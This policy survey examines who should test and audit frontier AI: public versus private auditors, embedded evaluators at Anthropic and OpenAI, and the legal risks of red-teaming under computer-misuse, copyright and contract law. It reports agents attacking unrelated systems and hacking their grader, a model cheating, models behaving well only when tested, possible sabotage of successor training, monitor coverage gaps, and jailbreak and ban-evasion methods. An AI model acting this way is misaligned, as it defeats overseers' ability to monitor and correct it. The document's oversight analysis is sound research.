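*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the checking in nine existing oversight systems, eight in the United States and one in the EU, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It derives a three-step procedure from these cases.

1. **Criticality.** Ask how badly the product could harm outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how costly the developer's claims are to verify, and how sensitive the information is. If the answers are high, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work.
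2. **Efficiency.** Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most cheaply. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. **Suitability.** Match the audit to the kind of auditor whose strengths it needs most.

Different people can design an audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most black-box tests, as well as audits of companies' governance and security.

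This procedure describes what governments do in other industries, and Stein and colleagues did not measure whether it works. It also doesn't settle whether AI's auditors should be public or private. They scored each industry from 1 to 3 on the features that seem to call for public auditors. Finance scored 1.5, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could fall between 1.7 and 2.86. Someone who thinks AI is about as risky as finance could use the same procedure to argue for private auditors. But uncertainty about a risk counts towards criticality, so the procedure favours government auditors while the danger is poorly understood.

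Stein and colleagues also estimate that a country such as the United States could need hundreds of public staff for this work. They scaled the number of public auditors in other industries to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. This gave estimates of 100 to 200 staff based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The last estimate multiplies a real staff of about 40 by at least 31, so it is little more than a guess, and the paper itself warns about the method. The estimates would rise as the industry grows.

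Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, ask a narrower question: who should write the tests? A government institute can write its own, write them with contractors or pay others to do it, and AI companies can write them too. The report, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, promises nine criteria for choosing but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk:

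- the expertise it requires
- the sensitivity of the information
- the urgency of having a test
- the author's incentive to prevent the harm

The other four concern the method:

- the access to the model it requires
- its cost
- the technical skill it requires
- how easily others can verify that the finished test works

Choosing a tester then means first excluding anyone who lacks the necessary skills, clearance, access or money, and then comparing the remaining candidates on speed and independence. A candidate with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could detect a faulty test. A developer might therefore write a hacking challenge whose solution a program can check, but it would be a worse choice for a test that depends on the developer's own judgement of what counts as harmful.

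Some of the contributors worked at UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could all gain from the funding and access the report recommends. This is a reason to examine closely its case for a subsidised market, though the criteria do not favour any one kind of tester.

### Three cases

**A biological weapons test using classified knowledge.** Suppose testers want to know whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, and graders need classified information to recognise a correct answer. The possible harm is enormous, the information could help an attacker, and a serious test needs deep access to the model. Under both frameworks, this test suits a government institute, and Thurnherr and colleagues give a very similar example.

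But few biological tests need such secrecy. An uplift study can measure whether a model helps beginners with laboratory methods that are already public. For such studies, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to write tests that others can verify. Running these tests alongside classified ones would help make up for the fact that nobody without clearance can check a classified result.

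Many people outside government know how to break into computers, and much of the relevant knowledge is public. For a cyberattack test, Thurnherr and colleagues would again fund several outside groups to write black-box tests. Stein and colleagues would accept private testers for a standard set of hacking challenges, but would want a public body involved if the test needed deeper access or revealed how to attack a power grid. These answers are compatible, because a private group can write a test that a government institute then runs. The July incident suggests that the choice of tester should also depend on whether the tester can keep the model contained, a criterion neither framework lists.

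Thurnherr and colleagues give no worked example of a test for harms to ordinary users, such as one that checks whether a chatbot encourages users who talk about self-harm or makes lonely people depend on it. Such a test needs psychologists, doctors and speakers of many languages, but no security clearance. The harm may already be happening, so speed matters. On the Oxford Martin criteria, universities and other outside groups look best placed to write the test, with public money to keep them independent.

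Stein and colleagues would let the developer choose its own auditor only where the risk is well understood and the test is standardised. Neither is true here, so their reasoning favours having a public body appoint the auditors. Those auditors would also need the developer's records of how people use the product. These may contain private conversations, and a public body could set the terms for sharing them.

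Government institutes can also test AI models for manipulation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists the manipulation of human behaviour among UK AISI's main concerns, and the institute has studied whether chatbots admit to being AI and how they persuade people.

### Government testing first, and the danger of military use

The case for putting governments first is strongest for weapons-related capabilities, because governments have knowledge that others cannot lawfully get. They also need no money from developers. The strongest evidence against relying on them is CAISI, which kept its technical staff and access but lost control over what it published.

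A related danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. CAISI is officially the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government. That may make companies more willing to share models, but it gives CAISI the same reason as UK AISI to avoid upsetting them. A legal right of access would help, as would publication rules that neither companies nor ministers could waive.

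Governments might also use test access to improve their own ability to attack. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is valuable to an intelligence agency, which could exploit the flaws instead of reporting them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes EO 14409, an American executive order from June 2026. The order has the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, set the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decide which models meet it. The order also asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to those models before trusted partners receive them.

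Nothing public shows that the NSA has used this access for attacks. It could also use many of the same models after release, so it would mainly gain a head start and perhaps a version without safeguards. Governments could reduce the danger by giving the tests to a civilian body with no role in espionage, forbidding any other use of the model, and requiring the testers to report the software flaws they find. But outsiders would find it hard to confirm compliance because the tests are classified. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration had not even published the voluntary testing framework it finished in August.

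The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres that work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They could catch the NSA's technical mistakes but would do less to prevent offensive use, because the Defense Department also has an interest in offensive use.

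### Licensed private verifiers

The government could also license private auditors and require developers to hire one. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license and oversee these auditors. According to Transformer, it would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but would not force them to follow the auditor's recommendations. Private firms could expand faster than a government office, and no single political appointee could silence all of them.

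If developers choose and pay their auditors, though, the auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient, as they did in Gujarat. Licensing helps only if the body that grants licences checks the auditors' work and is willing to revoke licences. AI companies could capture that body, and so could established auditors who want to keep out competitors.

Accreditation, a formal endorsement of an evaluator's competence, is a milder form of control because evaluators can still work without it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies accredit evaluators after reviewing how they govern themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with endorsements for particular specialties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards but not run it. A specialty endorsement would suit a group like SecureBio,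 which can judge biological risks but has no reason to qualify in accounting for computing power.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to do most of this work, because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise and agility. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and recommend AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Audits at that level would give auditors more non-public information, rely less on the company's own claims and cover the whole company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 unfeasible for now.

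A label like this could mislead because the level measures only the strength of the evidence. A dangerous company could truthfully advertise an AAL-2 audit that reached alarming conclusions, so auditors should publish the level and the conclusion together. The two highest levels don't exist yet, so nobody can buy an audit that rules out serious deception by the company, even when the stakes would justify one. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that could win business from more auditing.

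### Wide access for unaffiliated researchers

Open researchers can look for problems that no official tester is looking for. As a group, they speak more languages, know more professions and have less reason to protect a relationship with a developer. They can do some of this work without special access, as the outsider who studied Fable 5.2's cheating did.

Open researchers' independence is hard to combine with deep access. A developer cannot safely give a model that will answer questions about weapons to everyone who asks for it. If 10 of 10,000 applicants were malicious and screening caught nine of them, one attacker would still get a model without refusals. Open researchers can also publish weak findings, or release a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed the vulnerability.

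Developers can match the access to the risk. Most work on harms to ordinary users needs only the public product and perhaps anonymised records. For deeper work, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest special research interfaces, or letting outsiders work on the company's own servers. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for good-faith researchers who follow established good practice, since many now risk losing their accounts or being sued. The conditions should not be so demanding that only established evaluators can meet them, because the value of open research comes largely from people whom neither a company nor a government would think to invite.

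## Evaluators working inside the company

Embedded evaluators, such as the METR team at Anthropic, see much of what the company's staff see, while open researchers mostly have the same access as the public.

### Why testing the finished model can come too late

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Apollo Research made its case for embedding evaluators inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the incident as a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computer systems unrelated to their task and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

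Apollo first argues that testing a model shortly before launch would be too late, because a misaligned model could do damage while only staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. It matters whether the company's monitors cover every internal use, and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions wherever it is running, but the company runs it on only 60% of internal use, it will catch 54% of harmful actions overall (0.9 × 0.6), and no test of the model would reveal the gap. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in early 2026, and a joint team from METR and Redwood Research, another research group, later attacked OpenAI's monitoring.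 Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

Evaluation awareness is the last reason to have evaluators work inside the company. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, records of its ordinary work for employees may be better evidence than another test, and those records are inside the company.

This argument is strongest for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will usually have to use the released product, so tests of the finished model and its safeguards still matter for misuse. Apollo also had an interest in the conclusion, because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

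### From reviewing documents to working inside

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much an outsider could learn from documents. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes. From 20 August 2025, a small METR team read redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, an internal critique of it, and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability.

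In one of its answers, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR could therefore correct the company through a document review, but only because it knew what to ask. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It also wanted to check the company's answers against what employees believed, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing.

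Evaluators' access then grew unevenly. For a month starting on 16 February 2026, METR could use the most capable internal models at four companies and read the models' raw reasoning. But some later work, such as the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, still relied only on documents.

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. The commitment was the first step in a plan to slow the pace of AI development. If companies promise to slow down, someone has to be able to check that they have, which a rival can't easily do from outside. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

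An embedded evaluator can come across a problem that no one thought to put on a checklist. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Anthropic also says it can't publish everything because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

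Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

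By contrast, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, describes a separate assignment for each of four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad: safety practices, incidents, models and training | A set topic for each assessor |
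| Systems seen | Nearly what the company's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and records |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, with limits on some subjects |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR's November assessment came out a week after its access to data ended | OpenAI can ask assessors to wait before publishing |
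| Termination | Ongoing, but Anthropic can withdraw access | Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will look for "subversion" at OpenAI, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment and control of itself or its successors. They will study whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which training rewards a model for its results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models.

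Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on conditions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part. These staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

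Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This undercuts the case for embedding evaluators, because risk from internal use is one of the main reasons Apollo gives for doing it. If Transluce finds something alarming in such a model, the public may not hear of it until the model is released, if it ever is. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives someone above the company's managers a chance to act. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it can't replace an outside reader.

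According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from system records. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would need one or the other to report it. If OpenAI declines to confirm a remark, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable in that a casual remark may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI make a true remark harder to publish by declining to confirm it.

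Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove evidence that is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This is a useful protection, though the evidence for an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will often be confidential.

### OpenAI's pilot and Altman's promise

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible, but he argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI said the pilot fulfilled its commitments under the White House accord, a claim he finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge. This looks to Mowshowitz like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something fuller.

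Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing, but this is hard if evaluators must first know whom to ask for.

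OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The critics are right that the pilot falls short of the access Altman promised. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Narrow assignments may still help the pilot produce good evidence. Apollo has four claims that its investigation could contradict, while a team with access to the whole company might spend months deciding what to investigate. Four organisations may also notice different things. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with "broader and deeper" access, but they have not settled the details.

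Goodfire's position has become more awkward since its selection. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might make another offer.

### A worked case: METR on AI research at Anthropic

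METR's 5 November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is the best evidence so far on what deep access produces. It is an imperfect test of the October terms because METR's access began on 12 August, two months before the announcement about embedding. METR also states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than the narrow redactions Anthropic described in October.

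Until 29 October, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and time with researchers who could explain them. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. One of the most useful items was the date each model became available to most employees. These dates let METR place models that were never publicly released on the same timeline as those that were, and measure progress inside the company without waiting for launches.

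Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. The team said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, which is a wide range for a number that Anthropic's safety policy uses as a threshold. The team based its judgement on evidence that the public can't see as well as on the benchmark estimate of 1.9.

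METR then tried to work out how much of the speed-up was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as an explanation. Its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace had exactly doubled, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR was much less sure of AI's share than of the speed-up itself, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about it.

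Staff also said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. This figure conflicts less with a twofold speed-up than it seems to, because any step that AI does not speed up limits the overall gain. Suppose, for illustration, that half the time needed to improve a model goes on staff work and half on waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff work 12 times faster but does not shorten the runs, the whole process takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster.

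Anthropic left METR's main conclusions about risk intact but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

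Anthropic's reason is believable, but it will remain a problem for this kind of assessment. The best evidence that AI is speeding up research will often show how the company is doing it, which is what competitors most want to know. So the faster progress becomes, the more reason a company will have to withhold evidence, just when outsiders most need to see it. METR's attitude to redactions has also changed. In 2025 it found that the relatively small redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report were justified on balance. In November 2026 it recorded the company's reason but, as Brinsa notes, did not endorse it.

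Readers can still check parts of METR's account. Anyone can fit a trend to the published scores and release dates of Anthropic's public models, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7. METR also published the range its estimate covers under different assumptions, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. If Anthropic later releases the models, outsiders can test whether their scores fit METR's account.

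Nobody outside the company can check the training measurements, most of what the researchers said, or the 80% estimate. A second evaluator could if Anthropic showed it the same evidence and let it say publicly whether it agreed. That would reveal nothing more to competitors, and readers would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

A second private opinion would probably not satisfy Cotra, who argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She also argues that safety standards can't develop if they rest on opaque judgement. METR's assessment supports her, since its most contestable number is a judgement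 based partly on evidence that other researchers can't examine. But this doesn't show that outsiders would have been better off without the assessment. METR's review of the August report drew on the same access, including a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less sure that the speed-up was below two.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Government examiners work on site at the largest American banks for most of the year, as Amodei suggested when he cited banking as a precedent. Like these examiners, evaluators inside an AI company can follow small changes over months, learn which records to trust, and notice when a confident answer from management doesn't match what they hear from staff.

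The legal position is very different. A federal examiner can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't withhold information on the grounds that it's commercially sensitive, and it can't end the examination. Obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove the executives responsible. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and nothing in the published terms suggests otherwise.

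METR can tell Anthropic that the monitor covers only 60% of internal use, and can then tell the public, subject to redaction. If Anthropic did nothing, METR could take no further step. A bank regulator that found a comparable gap in a bank's controls could order the bank to close it by a certain date.

Publicity is thus the embedded evaluator's main power, and bank examiners mostly lack it. American law keeps examination reports and ratings confidential, partly so that a bad rating doesn't start a run on the bank. Examiners can work under this secrecy because their legal powers let them make a bank act without public pressure. METR has no such powers, so each redaction weakens it more than secrecy weakens an examiner. For the same reason, Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports is the most valuable of its terms.

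Bank examiners also have clearer standards to measure against. Regulators set the minimum capital a bank must hold, and accounting rules define how to count it, so two examiners looking at the same bank should get similar figures. As Cotra points out, no comparable standards exist for a model's alignment. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, also stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

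Legal powers don't guarantee a good outcome either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The supervisors had found many of the problems and had the authority to insist on changes, but they didn't insist forcefully or soon enough. An AI evaluator with the same powers could make the same mistake, particularly after a year of sharing an office with the people it is supposed to challenge.

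In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law on frontier AI with five elements, including embedded evaluators. Such a law could make the comparison with banks more accurate, provided it let evaluators demand records and prevented companies from removing them.

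## Permission to test under computer misuse, copyright and contract law

An embedded evaluator has an agreement that sets out what it may examine, but most people who test frontier models have only a customer account and the terms of service they accepted. Those terms often forbid things a tester needs to do, such as trying to make the model explain how to carry out an attack. A researcher who breaks them could face three consequences.

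| | Who acts | What they need | What the researcher may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | A public prosecutor | Proof of an offence, including what the researcher knew or intended | Money or liberty |
| Breach of contract | The developer, in a civil court | Proof that the researcher broke a term, and of loss if it wants substantial damages | Money |
| Account suspension | The developer, on its own | Usually just its own decision | Access to the model |

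### Computer crime in the United States

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It punishes people who get information from a computer by deliberately using it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It covers practically every computer connected to the internet, including the ones that run a developer's models. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison, and people who suffer certain kinds of damage or loss can also sue.

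An outside hacker who has no permission to use a computer acts "without authorization", while someone who has permission but takes information they are not entitled to obtain "exceeds authorized access". For years, courts disagreed about whether the second category included people who used a valid login for a forbidden purpose. If it did, breaking a website's terms of service could be a federal crime.

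In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had not exceeded his authorised access when he looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. His department allowed such searches only for police work, but the Court reasoned that his login entitled him to see the record and his motive made no difference. It described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular part of it. An employee who takes a file for a bad reason does not exceed her authorised access if she is allowed to open the folder it is in, but does if that folder is closed to her.

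Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who has permission to park a car but takes it for a joyride. The majority replied that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals, including employees who read the news on a work computer.

In one footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can close a gate, or whether a contract or policy can too. The next footnote links authorisation to authentication, which means checking a user's credentials. The legal site Lawfare reads this as suggesting that the test might depend on whether someone got past a check such as a password. The digital-rights group EFF likewise thinks that companies will not easily turn a breach of their terms of service into a crime through clever drafting. Both readings are plausible, but a later court could still decide that some contract terms close a gate.

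*Sandvig v. Barr*, decided the year before by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, is closer to AI testing. Two computer scientists planned to test whether hiring websites ranked candidates differently by race or gender by creating fictitious job seekers and vacancies, which the sites' terms forbade. The judge held that this would not be a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that terms of service give poor notice of what is criminal because they are long, changeable and seldom read, and that enforcing them through criminal law would let each website owner decide what counts as a crime. In his reading, only someone who gets past an "authentication gate", such as a password check, acts without authorisation. He added that breaking the terms might still lead to civil liability. ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) notes that the decision does not bind courts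 outside the District of Columbia.

Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. State prosecutors and private companies don't have to follow the policy, and the department can withdraw it. It is also unclear whether the policy covers research on other kinds of flaw. A jailbreak that produces attack instructions might count as a security flaw, but a chatbot's tendency to give women worse career advice probably wouldn't.

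### Copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, even if nothing is copied. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have some protection. In the round that ended in 2024, AI researchers sought an exemption for work on problems such as bias and harmful output.

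The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption, partly because the Copyright Office thought that section 1201 did not apply to the researchers' main techniques. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law lists three: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. The Center has an interest in presenting the clarification as a success, because its Hacking Policy Council had asked for it.

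The clarification helps researchers, but it protects them less than an exemption would. It covers only the listed techniques, and a court could disagree with the Copyright Office. Breaking the encryption on a model's files to study bias would probably still be illegal. The clarification also concerns only section 1201, so using a listed technique may still violate the CFAA. The next round of section 1201 rulemaking is due in 2027.

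### Britain and the European Union

Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function in order to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. The prosecution does not have to prove damage or a dishonest purpose, and Parliament passed the Act without a defence for public-interest research.

British courts have also interpreted permission more strictly than the US Supreme Court did in *Van Buren*. In a 1999 case, an American Express employee looked up customer accounts she had not been assigned, although her login could open them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that permission to view some accounts was not permission to view others of the same kind. A British tester therefore can't assume that access is lawful just because no technical barrier prevents it.

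In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced plans for a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits. If the defence covered only security vulnerabilities, it would leave AI testers with the same gap as the American charging policy.

EU law sets some common rules but leaves much of the protection of researchers to national governments. A 2013 directive requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access a computer system without right by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive from 2022, requires each member state to appoint a body that can pass vulnerability reports between researchers and companies, but it doesn't give researchers immunity from prosecution.

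Belgium went further in 2023 by protecting researchers who promptly report a vulnerability to the organisation concerned and the national cybersecurity centre, do no more than necessary to find it, and get the centre's permission before publishing. Portugal adopted similar protection in December 2025. The same test could therefore be lawful in one EU member state and risky in another. These laws were also designed for flaws in software and networks, so it's unclear how well they cover a prompt that makes a model give a dangerous answer.

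### Getting round a refusal

In the United States, a researcher is unlikely to commit a crime by using her own account to get a public model to answer a question it normally refuses. She logs in with her own credentials, and the refusal is part of the model's output, not a check on who she is. The Copyright Office's view would also help her if anyone invoked section 1201. Her legal risk would be much greater if her prompt made the model reveal another customer's files, because those are in an area she isn't allowed to access.

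British law is less certain here. A prosecutor could argue that the terms of service limited the researcher's permission and that she knew it. The American Express case gives this argument some support, but it concerned other people's accounts, while the researcher got an unwanted answer to her own question.

She has probably broken her contract, because developers' terms commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards. The developer might struggle to prove much loss from one private experiment, but companies do raise such conduct in court. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that OpenAI, in seeking to dismiss a lawsuit by *The New York Times*, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

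Suspension is a more immediate risk. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that companies have suspended good-faith researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They say fear of suspension leads some researchers to wait for others to go first, choose less sensitive topics, or share findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem is.

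### Evading an account ban

If the developer bans the researcher and she opens another account under a false name, she is more likely to be committing a crime. *Sandvig* quotes an earlier appeals court decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which held that a person can break the CFAA by accessing a computer after its owner has explicitly revoked permission. The researchers in *Sandvig* also planned to use false accounts, but no website had banned them. The judge expressly left open whether a cease-and-desist letter could revoke someone's permission to visit pages that are otherwise public.

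The prosecution has a stronger case when the ban is from a service that requires a login, because the developer had already restricted access and then revoked this user's. The user could reply that the developer let her back in when it accepted her new registration. The wording of the ban may matter, because an automated notice that an account has broken a rule is weaker evidence than a letter telling her personally not to return.

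The Copyright Office's view that opening a new account does not violate section 1201 would not protect her from a CFAA charge. To sue her under the CFAA, the developer would normally have to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which can include the cost of investigating what she did. In Britain, the ban would help a prosecutor prove that she knew her access was unauthorised.

### Safe harbors and the risk of misuse

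Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy for reporting flaws. Under the technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts. A developer that offered only the legal promise could still end a project by suspending the researcher's account.

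Prior permission can also reduce the risk of prosecution. Liability under the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act depends largely on what the computer's owner allows, so a test that the owner has clearly authorised may not be an offence. A promise not to sue gives less protection, because it does not clearly grant permission and does not bind prosecutors.

One objection is that such promises would shelter misuse, since someone who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, however, protection would depend on obeying the law and reporting findings responsibly, and a researcher might have to justify her conduct afterwards. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, because an attacker who used the instructions would lose its protection and is unlikely to have feared a lawsuit over terms of service anyway.

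Judging afterwards whether someone was a genuine researcher works less well for the technical safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts from suspension. An attacker whose account stays open may get what he wants before anyone rules that he was not a researcher. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* acknowledges that telling researchers from attackers is difficult, but suggests that independent third parties could help. A developer could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or it could give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Prior approval is safer but may exclude people without the right connections. With an appeal, the developer could still suspend a suspicious account at once, and a genuine researcher would lose access only until her appeal succeeded.

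Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic still reserved the sole right to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith, which made the protection hard to rely on when findings embarrassed the company. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering payments for jailbreaks that work across many topics, but researchers initially needed an invitation to take part.

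The EU Code of Practice combines both kinds of protection. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators who receive access under the Code. The commitment covers only evaluators the company has accepted, and they must follow its disclosure procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

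Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) looked at ten frontier AI bills, four of which had become law, in seven American states. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbor. Disclose.io worries that a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to block requests that look like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the target. It presents this as an inference and notes that developers refused such requests before the bills existed.

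Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing permission to test, because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack under that law, but a developer may still treat it as misuse and close the researcher's account.

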